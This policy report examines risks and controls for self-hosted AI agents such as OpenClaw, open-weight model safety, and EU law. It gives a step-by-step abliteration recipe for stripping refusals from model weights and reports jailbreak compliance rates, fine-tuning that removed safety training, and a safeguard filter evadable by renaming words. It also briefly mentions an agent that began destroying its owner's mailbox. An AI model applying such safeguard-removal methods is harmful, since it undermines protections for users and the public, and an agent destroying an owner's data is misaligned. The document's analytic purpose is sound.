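In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, a wording meant to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself, so the DeepSeek result reflects the model and not any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

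GLM-5.2 did better here too, refusing most of 30 malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working exploit step by step, without openly malicious wording. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found the same problem with the more capable Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

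These tests measure what people can get from a model by wording alone, so they understate what is possible with an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can change them. A cheap method is abliteration:

1. Run the model on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, and record its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way).
2. Subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, *r*, that is strongly associated with refusing.
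3. Edit the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction. If *r* has length 1, each affected weight matrix *W* becomes *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

The edited model keeps most of its abilities and refuses far less. An owner doesn't have to edit the model themselves, because people share edited versions online.

Further training can also undermine a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an API model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service for customised training. API models are therefore at risk too, but their developers can inspect the training examples, close the account and delete the customised version. Nobody else has these controls over an open-weight model stored on a user's own computer.

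### Withdrawing a faulty model

If the developer of an API model finds a serious fault, it can replace the model on its servers, and agents that use the model switch to the new one without their owners doing anything. The new model can be much harder to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

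The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and ask inference hosts to drop the old one, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *Ollama in the Wild*, which tracked model servers on the internet from February 2025 to February 2026, found that Llama 3, released in April 2024, was still among the ten most common models.

The permanence of open weights also has advantages. An owner who has tested an agent for months can keep exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a model behind an API can retire it or change its behaviour without the owner's agreement. This is a good reason for someone who relies on an agent every day to prefer open weights.

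### Hardware and cost

The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. People who run models at home often use 4 bits instead of the usual 16, with some loss of quality. The conversation needs extra memory. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), OpenClaw's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone came to about 15,000 tokens, which take a slow computer some time to process.

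At 4 bits, Qwen 3.5 4B takes about 2 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Medium post, describes an OpenClaw agent that used this model on a Mac mini. OpenClaw's security audit rated the setup a critical problem because a small model had web access with the sandbox off, so OpenClaw's developers seem to expect small models to need tighter limits.

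OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB of memory, so running it at home requires an expensive machine with perhaps 96 GB available to the model. The newer Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 GB and runs on a high-end gaming card. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* used both models with OpenClaw, but ran them on a cloud service.

GLM-5.2 generally needs data-centre hardware. CAISI ran it on NVIDIA's H200, B200 and B300 chips, even though it used an 8-bit version, which takes less memory. Some enthusiasts run models of this class at home by linking several expensive computers, but most people who want to use one will pay an inference host.

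Smaller models are much less capable. In tests that CAISI published in December 2025, gpt-oss solved 43% of a set of real software problems, compared with 56% for the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking and 67% for Claude Opus 4. The large open-weight models are closer to the best API models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Open-weight models are often cheaper per token, but they can cost more per task if they need more tokens. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it on cost, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

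Running a model at home saves money only for heavy users. Suppose a hosted model costs $1 per million tokens and a suitable home machine costs $4,000. An agent that only runs its half-hourly checks might use a million tokens a day, so the machine would take about 11 years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. At ten million tokens a day, it would take 400 days. Most people who buy the machine probably do so for privacy or independence.

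### Which models owners use

In a mid-2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens and API models produced 30.9%, counting only models classified as open or closed. The leading open-weight models changed every few months, from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, then to newer releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent.

The 69% figure covers all kinds of software that use OpenRouter, not only personal agents. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices and switch often. Like OpenRouter's app rankings, the snapshot leaves out everyone who doesn't go through OpenRouter, and a few heavy users of cheap models can outweigh many light users of expensive ones. The snapshot shows that open-weight use is large, but the share of agent owners who use open-weight models could easily be below half.

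*Ollama in the Wild* gives a rare view of models that people run themselves. Ollama has no built-in password protection. It normally accepts connections only from the same computer, but its official Docker image and many tutorials open it to other machines. Over the year, the researchers scanned daily and found 152,137 addresses where anyone could use the model. About a quarter of them appeared on only one day, and 16,059 were online on the last day of scanning.

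The most common model was smollm2:135m, a 271 MB model far too weak to run a useful agent. The ten most common models all had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the year covered by the study had passed before OpenClaw became popular, and many of these servers probably had nothing to do with agents. Still, they show that people who host a model often choose a small one.

An open server is a security problem for its owner and for others. Strangers can use it to run their own agents, with no account and no company checking for misuse. They can also delete or create models, so someone could in principle replace the model an owner's agent depends on with an altered copy.

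### Do open weights put agents beyond reach?

Nobody can monitor or stop an agent that uses an open-weight model in a fully local setup. People sometimes argue that this is true of all agents that use open-weight models, but they assume that most of these models run on their owners' hardware.

Much of the use of open-weight models still goes through companies. Every token in OpenRouter's 69.1% passed through OpenRouter and then through a company that ran the model. Kimi models were among the leaders on OpenRouter in late 2025 and early 2026, but according to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded less than 5% as often in its first month as gpt-oss was in its own first month. Downloads are a crude measure of use because one host can serve thousands of customers from a single copy. For the same reason, a popular open-weight model can depend on a handful of companies.

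People who run the model themselves may still do so on rented machines. Among the exposed Ollama addresses whose hostnames suggested the operator, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and about 15% to home internet connections. The true share of home users is probably higher, because home routers hide most of them from scans.

At present, the typical agent on a strong open-weight model depends on an inference host that could see its traffic and cut it off. Agents whose models run on their owners' hardware have no such host, but they mostly use weaker models. An owner whose host cuts off the agent can move the same model to another host or a rented server, which isn't possible with Claude or GPT. If small models keep improving, a home machine will eventually run something as capable as GLM-5.2, and far more agents will then be able to run without an inference host. A criminal who can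 afford the hardware for a large model can already do this.

### The dispute over restrictions

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

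The chairs therefore object to Chinese models, not to open weights in general. CAISI's 2025 results support some of their concern. Besides the hijacking and jailbreak findings, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. An agent that summarises the news could pass these on to its owner. But a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. A rule based on hijacking tests would probably treat GLM-5.2 quite differently from R1-0528, and could also exclude an American model that did badly on them. The proposed bans wouldn't stop a private owner from downloading a Chinese model.

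Gomes, who works for the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to downloadable models can make AI less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no GPUs, the chips that run large models. For much of the world, downloaded models are one of the few ways to use AI without sending data abroad. If governments restrict them without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and providers in less regulated countries, where oversight is even weaker.

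His evidence for this shift is indirect. It includes a US case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. A ban could lead some users to hide their activity and still reduce misuse overall, because many people won't bother to evade it.

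Gomes proposes building controls into chips that would, for example, let a chip prove what it is running and limit large jobs that haven't been verified. These controls might help against misuse at data-centre scale. They suit personal agents poorly, because home computers already in use lack them and, as Gomes acknowledges, removing a model's safety training takes very little computing power.

Limiting the publication of future models would work better than limiting models already in circulation. But it would also take away the privacy and permanence that draw careful owners to open weights, and a government could enforce the limits only against developers in its own country. The strongest open-weight models in these tests come from China, so American limits would leave owners with much the same choice of models.

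## Which companies can still restrict an agent

Limits on new models wouldn't stop agents that already run on existing ones. But those agents still need an internet connection and accounts to act on, and most need a company to run their model. Each of these is a lever, meaning something an agent depends on that another party can withhold, restrict or attach conditions to. Companies can use most levers under their own terms of service, even if no law requires it.

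Four questions help to compare levers:

- Does the lever reach this setup? A model developer can cut off an API setup but not a fully local one.
- Can the company pick out harmful agents, or only agents in general?
- How easily can the owner replace what the company takes away?
- Whom else does it hurt?

### Anthropic's subscription changes

Before April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription for a flat $20 to $200 a month instead of paying for each token through the API. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that this would end the next day. *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Pro and Max plans stopped covering OpenClaw and that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all outside harnesses. Owners could still use Claude with an API key or through a new pay-as-you-go system called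 "extra usage". Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30% off usage bought in advance.

Anthropic's stated reasons were capacity and cost, not safety. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quotes Cherny saying that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web estimated that an agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access. That must describe extreme use, because $1,000 buys more than 300 million input tokens at Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million. But even a nearly idle agent that runs a 20,000-token check every half hour would cost about $86 a month at that price, more than four times the $20 plan. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the bill.

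The shortage of capacity was probably real, since Anthropic had already tightened its usage limits at peak times, but the company also had a commercial interest in the change. Its subscriptions still covered its own programming tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that Claude Code competes with outside tools built on the same API. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out open source. By his account, he and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate and got only a week's delay.

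Anthropic enforced the rule by recognising the harness. Later in April, Steinberger wrote in a Hacker News comment that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model, although Cherny had already said publicly that OpenClaw could work through Claude Code's command-line program. Steinberger called the filter trivial to get around "with a few renames". Neas reports in *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together* that Cherny attributed some of the blocking to an overactive abuse classifier. Reece (2026) recounts in *Peter Steinberger temporarily blocked from Claude* that Anthropic also briefly blocked Steinberger, who said he used Claude only to test OpenClaw updates.

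In mid-May Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would again cover outside agents, but through a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called the plan a major reversal with a catch. Anthropic would charge full API rates against the credit, so heavy users would exhaust it quickly, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*.

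The credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* suggests several reasons, including Anthropic's reported plans to go public and possible price cuts at OpenAI, but Anthropic said only that it was revising the plan. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

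Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently allows subscribers to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, but forbids other developers from collecting subscription logins or routing users' requests through them. Anthropic can enforce this without notice. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* describes how OpenClaw can pass requests to the owner's own installation of Claude Code without reading the login, which fits these terms fairly well. But OpenClaw also lets owners paste in a long-lived subscription token, which is harder to reconcile with the ban on collecting logins.

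The April change would have been a poor way to restrict harmful agents, although that wasn't its purpose. It affected only owners who paid by subscription. Its filter would have blocked someone booking dentist appointments, while a fraudster could have avoided it by renaming a few words. The change hurt hobbyists most, some of whom reported that their costs had risen 10 to 50 times. Banning an account for misuse, as Anthropic did after the 2025 spying campaign, is much better targeted because the company acts on what the requests contain.

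Restricting agents can also weaken a company's control over them. Axios found that some owners had begun to look at local models to avoid usage limits. If they switch, Anthropic can no longer cut them off or detect misuse.

### Google's restriction

Google had done something similar in February, when it cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's programming platform, to get more use of its Gemini models. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind called this "malicious usage" and complained that the extra load had degraded the service for other customers. He acknowledged that some affected users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*.

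Some owners, including people who had connected OpenClaw to Gmail, said they had lost their whole Google accounts. Google DeepMind said it had cut off only Antigravity. One owner posted a reply from Google in a thread on its developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. In that reply, Google said the restriction was wider and included its command-line program for Gemini. Google staff announced that everyone affected would be unbanned automatically, but the same thread also contains a warning that using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login still violates the terms. Steinberger said OpenClaw would drop its support for Google.

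Even if the reports of lost accounts were wrong, the owners had reason to worry. A mistaken suspension could do far more damage when one company supplies someone's model, mailbox and photo storage than when it supplies only the model.

### Whether owners switched

An owner who loses access to Claude can choose another model in OpenClaw's settings. Besides pay-as-you-go models, OpenClaw lists subscription-style options from OpenAI, Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI. Neas moved to GPT-5.4. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that after the May announcement, people who replied to Anthropic online said they were leaving for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use. The replies are weak evidence that customers actually left, since people who threaten to cancel a subscription often keep it.

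OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter now goes mostly to models from companies other than Anthropic. In early December, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed 504 models in use, with none from Anthropic in the month's top ten. StepFun's Step 5 Preview was first with 3.03 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tenth with 125 billion, so no Claude model can have had more than 125 billion.

*China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese models already handled more than three times as many tokens on OpenRouter as American ones in the last full week of March, so their lead can't be attributed to the April change. OpenRouter's figures also leave out subscriptions, so they wouldn't show an owner moving from a Claude plan to a Codex plan.

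The evidence shows that owners can switch models easily, but broader studies of OpenRouter also leave open how many did. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, while models from the four leading American labs handled only 23% in July 2026. But the labs' absolute traffic kept rising, so much of the shift may have come from new users and new tasks. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the last month of its data. Most applications therefore stay with one model when nothing forces them to move.

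### Inference hosts and routers

An inference host that runs an open-weight model for an agent can cut the agent off. Because the host receives every prompt, it could choose to block only harmful use. Ansari points out that controls outside the model can keep working even after someone has trained away the model's refusals.

But a banned owner can move to another host that runs the same model. Some researchers want companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari notes that such checks suit a few large customers who train models for weeks. An inference host would have to apply them to huge numbers of small, automated requests. The checks would also reduce every private owner's anonymity, and a host in a country that didn't require them could keep serving anyone.

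A router that closes an owner's account blocks their access to hundreds of models at once, but the owner can still connect to the hosts directly. An owner can also buy access from a relay, which resells other companies' models. If the relay uses its own account with the developer, the developer can't easily ban one owner without cutting off the relay's other customers.

Relays carry a risk for the owner too, because they may deliver a cheaper model than the one they sell. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested a way to detect this on simulated mixtures of answers. The test detected every case in which Claude Haiku or a GLM model supplied a quarter of the answers in place of Claude Opus or GPT-6 Astra, but only 4% of cases in which Luna replaced Astra for the same share. An owner who relies on a strong model to resist hostile emails could therefore be using a weaker one without knowing.

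### Code hosts, harness makers and ClawHub

GitHub could remove OpenClaw's code, and npm could remove the package. This would make new installations harder, but installed agents would keep running, and the MIT licence allows anyone to publish the code elsewhere. Removal would also delay security fixes for users of the official version, which could make the remaining agents more dangerous.

OpenClaw's maintainers can restrict agents more gently, through the default settings. To follow Anthropic's rules as he understood them, Steinberger made OpenClaw turn off the half-hourly check and other token-heavy features whenever it ran through Claude's command-line program. Such a change reaches all three setups if owners install the update. Owners who object can skip the update or turn the features back on, so defaults work best against carelessness.

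ClawHub can be more precise, because it can remove one malicious skill without affecting owners who don't use it. But removal comes too late for anyone who has already run the skill, and its author can publish it on another site. Mistaken flags also harm honest authors.

### Server-rental companies and internet providers

A company that rents out the server an agent runs on can shut down the whole machine, including the gateway and any scripts the agent has left running. This would also take any website or other program on the server offline. The company can see unusual volumes of traffic and receive complaints from victims, which helps it find agents that send spam or attack other computers. It is less likely to notice an agent that quietly misuses its owner's mailbox. An owner with a backup can move the agent to another company's server within hours.

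So far, these companies have mostly encouraged people to run agents. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes how major Chinese cloud companies rushed to create their own versions of OpenClaw after Steinberger joined OpenAI. Cloud companies earn money from every server they rent out, so they have little reason to restrict agents in general, though they still have reason to act on complaints about a particular one.

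An internet provider can disconnect an agent running in someone's home, whichever model it uses. Everyone else in the household would lose their connection too, and the owner could reconnect the agent through a phone. A fully local agent could still run commands and change files on its machine while offline.

### Email, chat and payment companies

Email and chat companies have one of the few controls that work equally well on all three setups. If an email company revokes the token that gives an agent access to a mailbox, the agent loses access even if its model runs on the owner's own computer. The owner can still use the mailbox, so revoking the token does much less harm than suspending the account.

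If a company cuts off an agent's access, how easily the owner can replace it depends on the account. Setting up a new Telegram bot takes minutes, but a new email address won't have the old messages, and contacts will still write to the old address. The owner may be able to restore the agent's access to the old mailbox by letting it use a browser signed in to the account. To prevent that, the mail company would have to recognise the agent in the browser or suspend the account.

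These companies can detect some kinds of harm, such as thousands of identical messages, but they can't easily tell whether an owner wanted a particular email sent. A limit on sending would also affect people who send legitimate newsletters.

A card company can decline a payment or cancel a card. It sees the shop and the amount, which may be enough to detect a stolen card, but an unwanted purchase by an agent looks much like one the owner requested. Cancelling the card can also stop the agent's model if the owner pays for the model with the same card. No card company can block payments in cryptocurrency from the owner's own wallet, so an agent with the wallet's key can keep spending.

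### Websites

A website can refuse an agent in any setup, but it has to recognise the agent first. Many sites use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but visitors can ignore it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block such visitors.

Kang and colleagues tested whether a site could identify agents by fingerprinting, which means recognising a program from the traces it leaves. They sent six agents through a test site 30 times each. Three were the agents of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and three were the open-source programs AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Thirty people and three conventional web crawlers also visited the site, which recorded four kinds of trace:

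- the timing of requests
- technical details of the encrypted connection
- headers, the labels that a browser sends with each request
- mouse movements, key presses and other behaviour on the page

Some agents were easy to spot. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't produce. Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys. A classifier trained on these traces identified 85.7% of visits correctly from timing alone, 82.0% from headers and 76.7% from connection details. Behaviour on the page identified every agent and every person, with or without the other traces. (The crawlers didn't interact with the pages, so this result leaves them out.)

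A site that wants to block an agent has to identify it before the visit ends. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was just over 60%. The network traces of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were so similar that a classifier using only headers or connection details never identified Gemini correctly.

The perfect score comes from a small, controlled test. The classifier trained on other visits by the same agents to the same site, and Kang and colleagues didn't test later versions or agents that tried to hide. The classifier made no mistakes on the human visits, but there were only 30 of them, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, which would be far too high for a busy shop. The human visitors also used the researchers' own laptop, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise it. When the team removed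 features that could reveal the source, the F1 score for recognising people from connection details fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

The test didn't include OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. An agent that works in the owner's normal browser would probably look more like a person at the network level, although its mouse movements might still reveal it. An agent that uses a site's API doesn't load a page, so the site has no mouse movements to examine.

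Fingerprinting also identifies only the program, not the task it is carrying out. If Andrew's gym had blocked all OpenClaw agents, it would have turned away people using them to make ordinary bookings.

A signed identity lets an agent show a website which operator it belongs to. The operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature using the published key. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works roughly like this. A site could use it to block one abusive operator's agents while still admitting those of other operators.

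But signatures work only if the agent's operator keeps using them. A large company will probably keep signing to protect its reputation, while the owner of a self-hosted agent can stop signing or create a new key. Websites could refuse every unsigned agent, but they would first have to recognise it as an agent, which brings back the problems of fingerprinting. A permanent key would also let websites link one owner's visits, a drawback for people who chose self-hosting for privacy.

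### Employers

An employer can restrict agents, even fully local ones, on its own computers, networks and accounts. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) recommends a policy that explicitly covers autonomous assistants, because staff may not think of a personal productivity tool as unauthorised software. It also suggests checking the company network for OpenClaw's connections and work computers for signs that it has been installed.

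These checks don't distinguish harmful agents from useful ones, so a strict ban would stop both. An employee can move the agent to a home computer, but the employer can still keep it out of the work mailbox, which may be what matters most to the company. Baker Botts thinks explaining the risks and offering approved alternatives may work better than a ban that people will get around.

### Agents whose owners have stopped paying attention

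Most of these restrictions are weak because the owner can replace what the company takes away. They are much stronger when the owner has forgotten the agent, because nobody will enter a new key or rent another server.

In an API setup, the model stops responding when a payment fails, the login expires or the developer retires that model. If the owner has chosen to run Claude through Claude Code and that route fails, OpenClaw doesn't silently switch to direct API billing. But if the bill is small, the owner may not notice it, and payments may continue for years. At full price, the input for a 20,000-token check every half hour would cost about $115 a month on Claude Opus 5.5, which most owners would notice, but less than $3 on Haiku 5.5. As models get cheaper, forgotten agents will probably run for longer.

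An agent that uses a hosted open-weight model normally stops for the same reasons, with the inference host in place of the developer. But OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* describes zero-cost models, and an unpaid bill can't stop an agent that uses one. It also describes a setting that lets OpenRouter choose a model for each request, so the agent can continue after a particular model disappears.

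If the gateway is on a rented server and nobody pays the bill, the rental company will eventually shut the server down, which stops everything running on it. On a home computer, the gateway and any scripts the agent has started can keep running after the model stops responding.

A fully local agent can run until the power goes off, the hardware fails or someone unplugs it. It may lose access to its accounts earlier, because tokens expire and companies can revoke them. It would then keep running but could do little beyond its own machine.

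The harness could shorten all of these cases by pausing scheduled jobs by default when the owner hasn't replied for, say, a month, and resuming them after a single message. This would pause the jobs of forgotten agents, while owners who wanted an agent to work unattended could turn the limit off.

The table shows what each lever can do while the owner is still paying attention.

| Lever | API setup | Hosted open-weight setup | Fully local setup | Easiest way around it |
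|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer closes an account | Stops the model | No effect, unless the developer is also the host | No effect | Another developer's model |
| Inference host or router closes an account | Stops the model if requests go through a router | Stops the model | No effect | Another host, often with the same model |
| Code host removes the harness | Hinders new installations and updates | The same | The same | A copy published elsewhere |
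| ClawHub removes a skill | Prevents new installations from ClawHub | The same | The same | Another source for the skill |
| Server-rental company shuts down a server | Stops the agent if it runs there | The same | Not involved | Another server or a home computer |
| Internet provider disconnects a home | Cuts off the model and online accounts | The same | Cuts off online accounts only | A phone connection |
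| Email or chat platform revokes a token | Blocks that route into the account | The same | The same | A new account or a signed-in browser |
| Payment company cancels a card | Stops card purchases and may stop the model | The same | Stops card purchases | Another card or cryptocurrency |
| Website blocks the agent | Blocks that site | The same | The same | The owner's normal browser |
| Employer bans the agent | Blocks it on work machines and accounts | The same | The same | A personal computer, without work accounts |

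## What governments and courts can reach

Much of what governments have done about self-hosted agents so far is to restrict their own employees or advise everyone else. They can also make rules for owners, harness makers and model developers. Courts can order any of them to pay for harm if the victim can find them.

### Restrictions and warnings

China has gone furthest in restricting self-hosted agents. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The notices varied in strictness, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Some staff had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Some at state banks and agencies also couldn't use it on personal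 phones connected to the employer's network, and one source said the ban covered the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval.

Chinese regulators also addressed companies outside the state sector. A national vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes alerts that told companies to limit access to sensitive data, audit their logs and ban unprotected use in finance and other key industries.

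Meanwhile, cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were promoting OpenClaw with subsidies worth millions of yuan. The restrictions protect the state's data and the subsidies support an industry, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. Neither does much to regulate agents that private owners run at home.

The effect of the restrictions is unclear. Bitsight's scans imply that exposed instances in China fell from about 36,000 on 10 June to 21,000 on 30 July, accounting for roughly 60% of the worldwide drop. But fading enthusiasm is at least as good an explanation, because the notices had gone out three months earlier and scans rarely find office computers behind a company firewall.

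Singapore chose advice. In May its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Much of the advice matches the limits that security researchers recommend, such as a separate device, dedicated accounts and several narrow agents in place of one that can do everything. IMDA adds some useful points about checking that these limits work:

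- Ask the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do, and confirm that it fails.
- Tell it to "clean up the folder", and confirm that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting files.
- Keep the off switch, the network rules and the logs somewhere the agent can't change them.
- Move the logs out of the default temporary folder, which the computer clears when it restarts.

IMDA also advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. An owner who followed this advice strictly would have to keep the agent out of most ordinary mailboxes. IMDA acknowledges the trade-off and wants owners to accept the risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

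The Dutch data-protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, a reply to questions from the Dutch parliament, Aerdts (2026) repeated the advice to be very restrained in using such agents and to keep them off systems with private or confidential data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued a similar statement, according to CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*. The head of the UK's data-protection authority, however, called agentic AI a future problem, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

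Financial regulators have more power over the organisations they supervise, because a bank has to answer its regulator, while a private owner can ignore a warning or never see it. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators have been questioning banks about AI agents and Chinese-built models.

### EU law and the people it binds

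Four EU laws could apply to a self-hosted agent, but each has an exception for private use or for open-source software. Only the GDPR already applies in full.

| Law | Main exception | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties of people who use AI for purely personal activity; many open-source systems | In stages; duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though "stewards" have lighter duties | Manufacturers' reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
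| GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) | Purely personal or household activity | Since May 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive | Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from a July 2026 amendment, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

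Most owners have few duties under these laws. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional activity (Springlex, 2024), so someone whose agent moves dentist appointments is not a deployer. If the same person runs a shop and has the agent rank job applicants, the exclusion no longer applies, and recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

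The GDPR's household exception works similarly, but an owner can fall outside it by publishing. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which involved a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a personal web page, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same exception in an earlier data-protection law didn't cover information that anyone on the internet could read. An agent that sorts its owner's mail is probably within the exception, but one that blogs about a named stranger probably isn't, and the owner may then have to correct or erase what it published.

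It is less clear how the AI Act applies to harness makers. The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption surprisingly limited. The transparency rules cover systems designed to interact directly with people, and Aerdts gives the example of an agent that can send emails or post comments on its own. Providers of such systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. OpenClaw can send emails and post comments on its own, so it probably can't rely on the open-source exemption here.

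But it's unclear who provides the system. The European Commission's guidance treats agents as AI systems because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). OpenClaw comes without a model, so its foundation could argue that it publishes only a component and that the owner completes the system. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. In 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025).

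The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. OpenClaw's foundation seems to fit well into the Act's category of open-source steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. From December 2027, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules.

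Manufacturers have much heavier duties. Their products must be secure in their default configuration, and serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nous Research could count as a manufacturer because it gives Hermes Agent away alongside paid services that work with it. A company that sells OpenClaw as a managed service or on a ready-made device more clearly counts as one. If the "secure by default" rule requires such companies to turn the sandbox on, it will protect non-technical users more than another warning would. But the rule won't bind someone who downloads the free version from a non-profit.

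The Product Liability Directive makes a similar distinction. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it explicitly treats software as a product. The free version of OpenClaw probably falls outside it, because the directive presumes that non-profits normally supply open-source software non-commercially. A company that builds the same code into a paid product is liable for defects in the code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

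The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. If a commercial agent destroyed someone's private mailbox, as Summer Yue's agent began to do, the owner might have a claim for the cost of restoring it. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or a breach of privacy alone.

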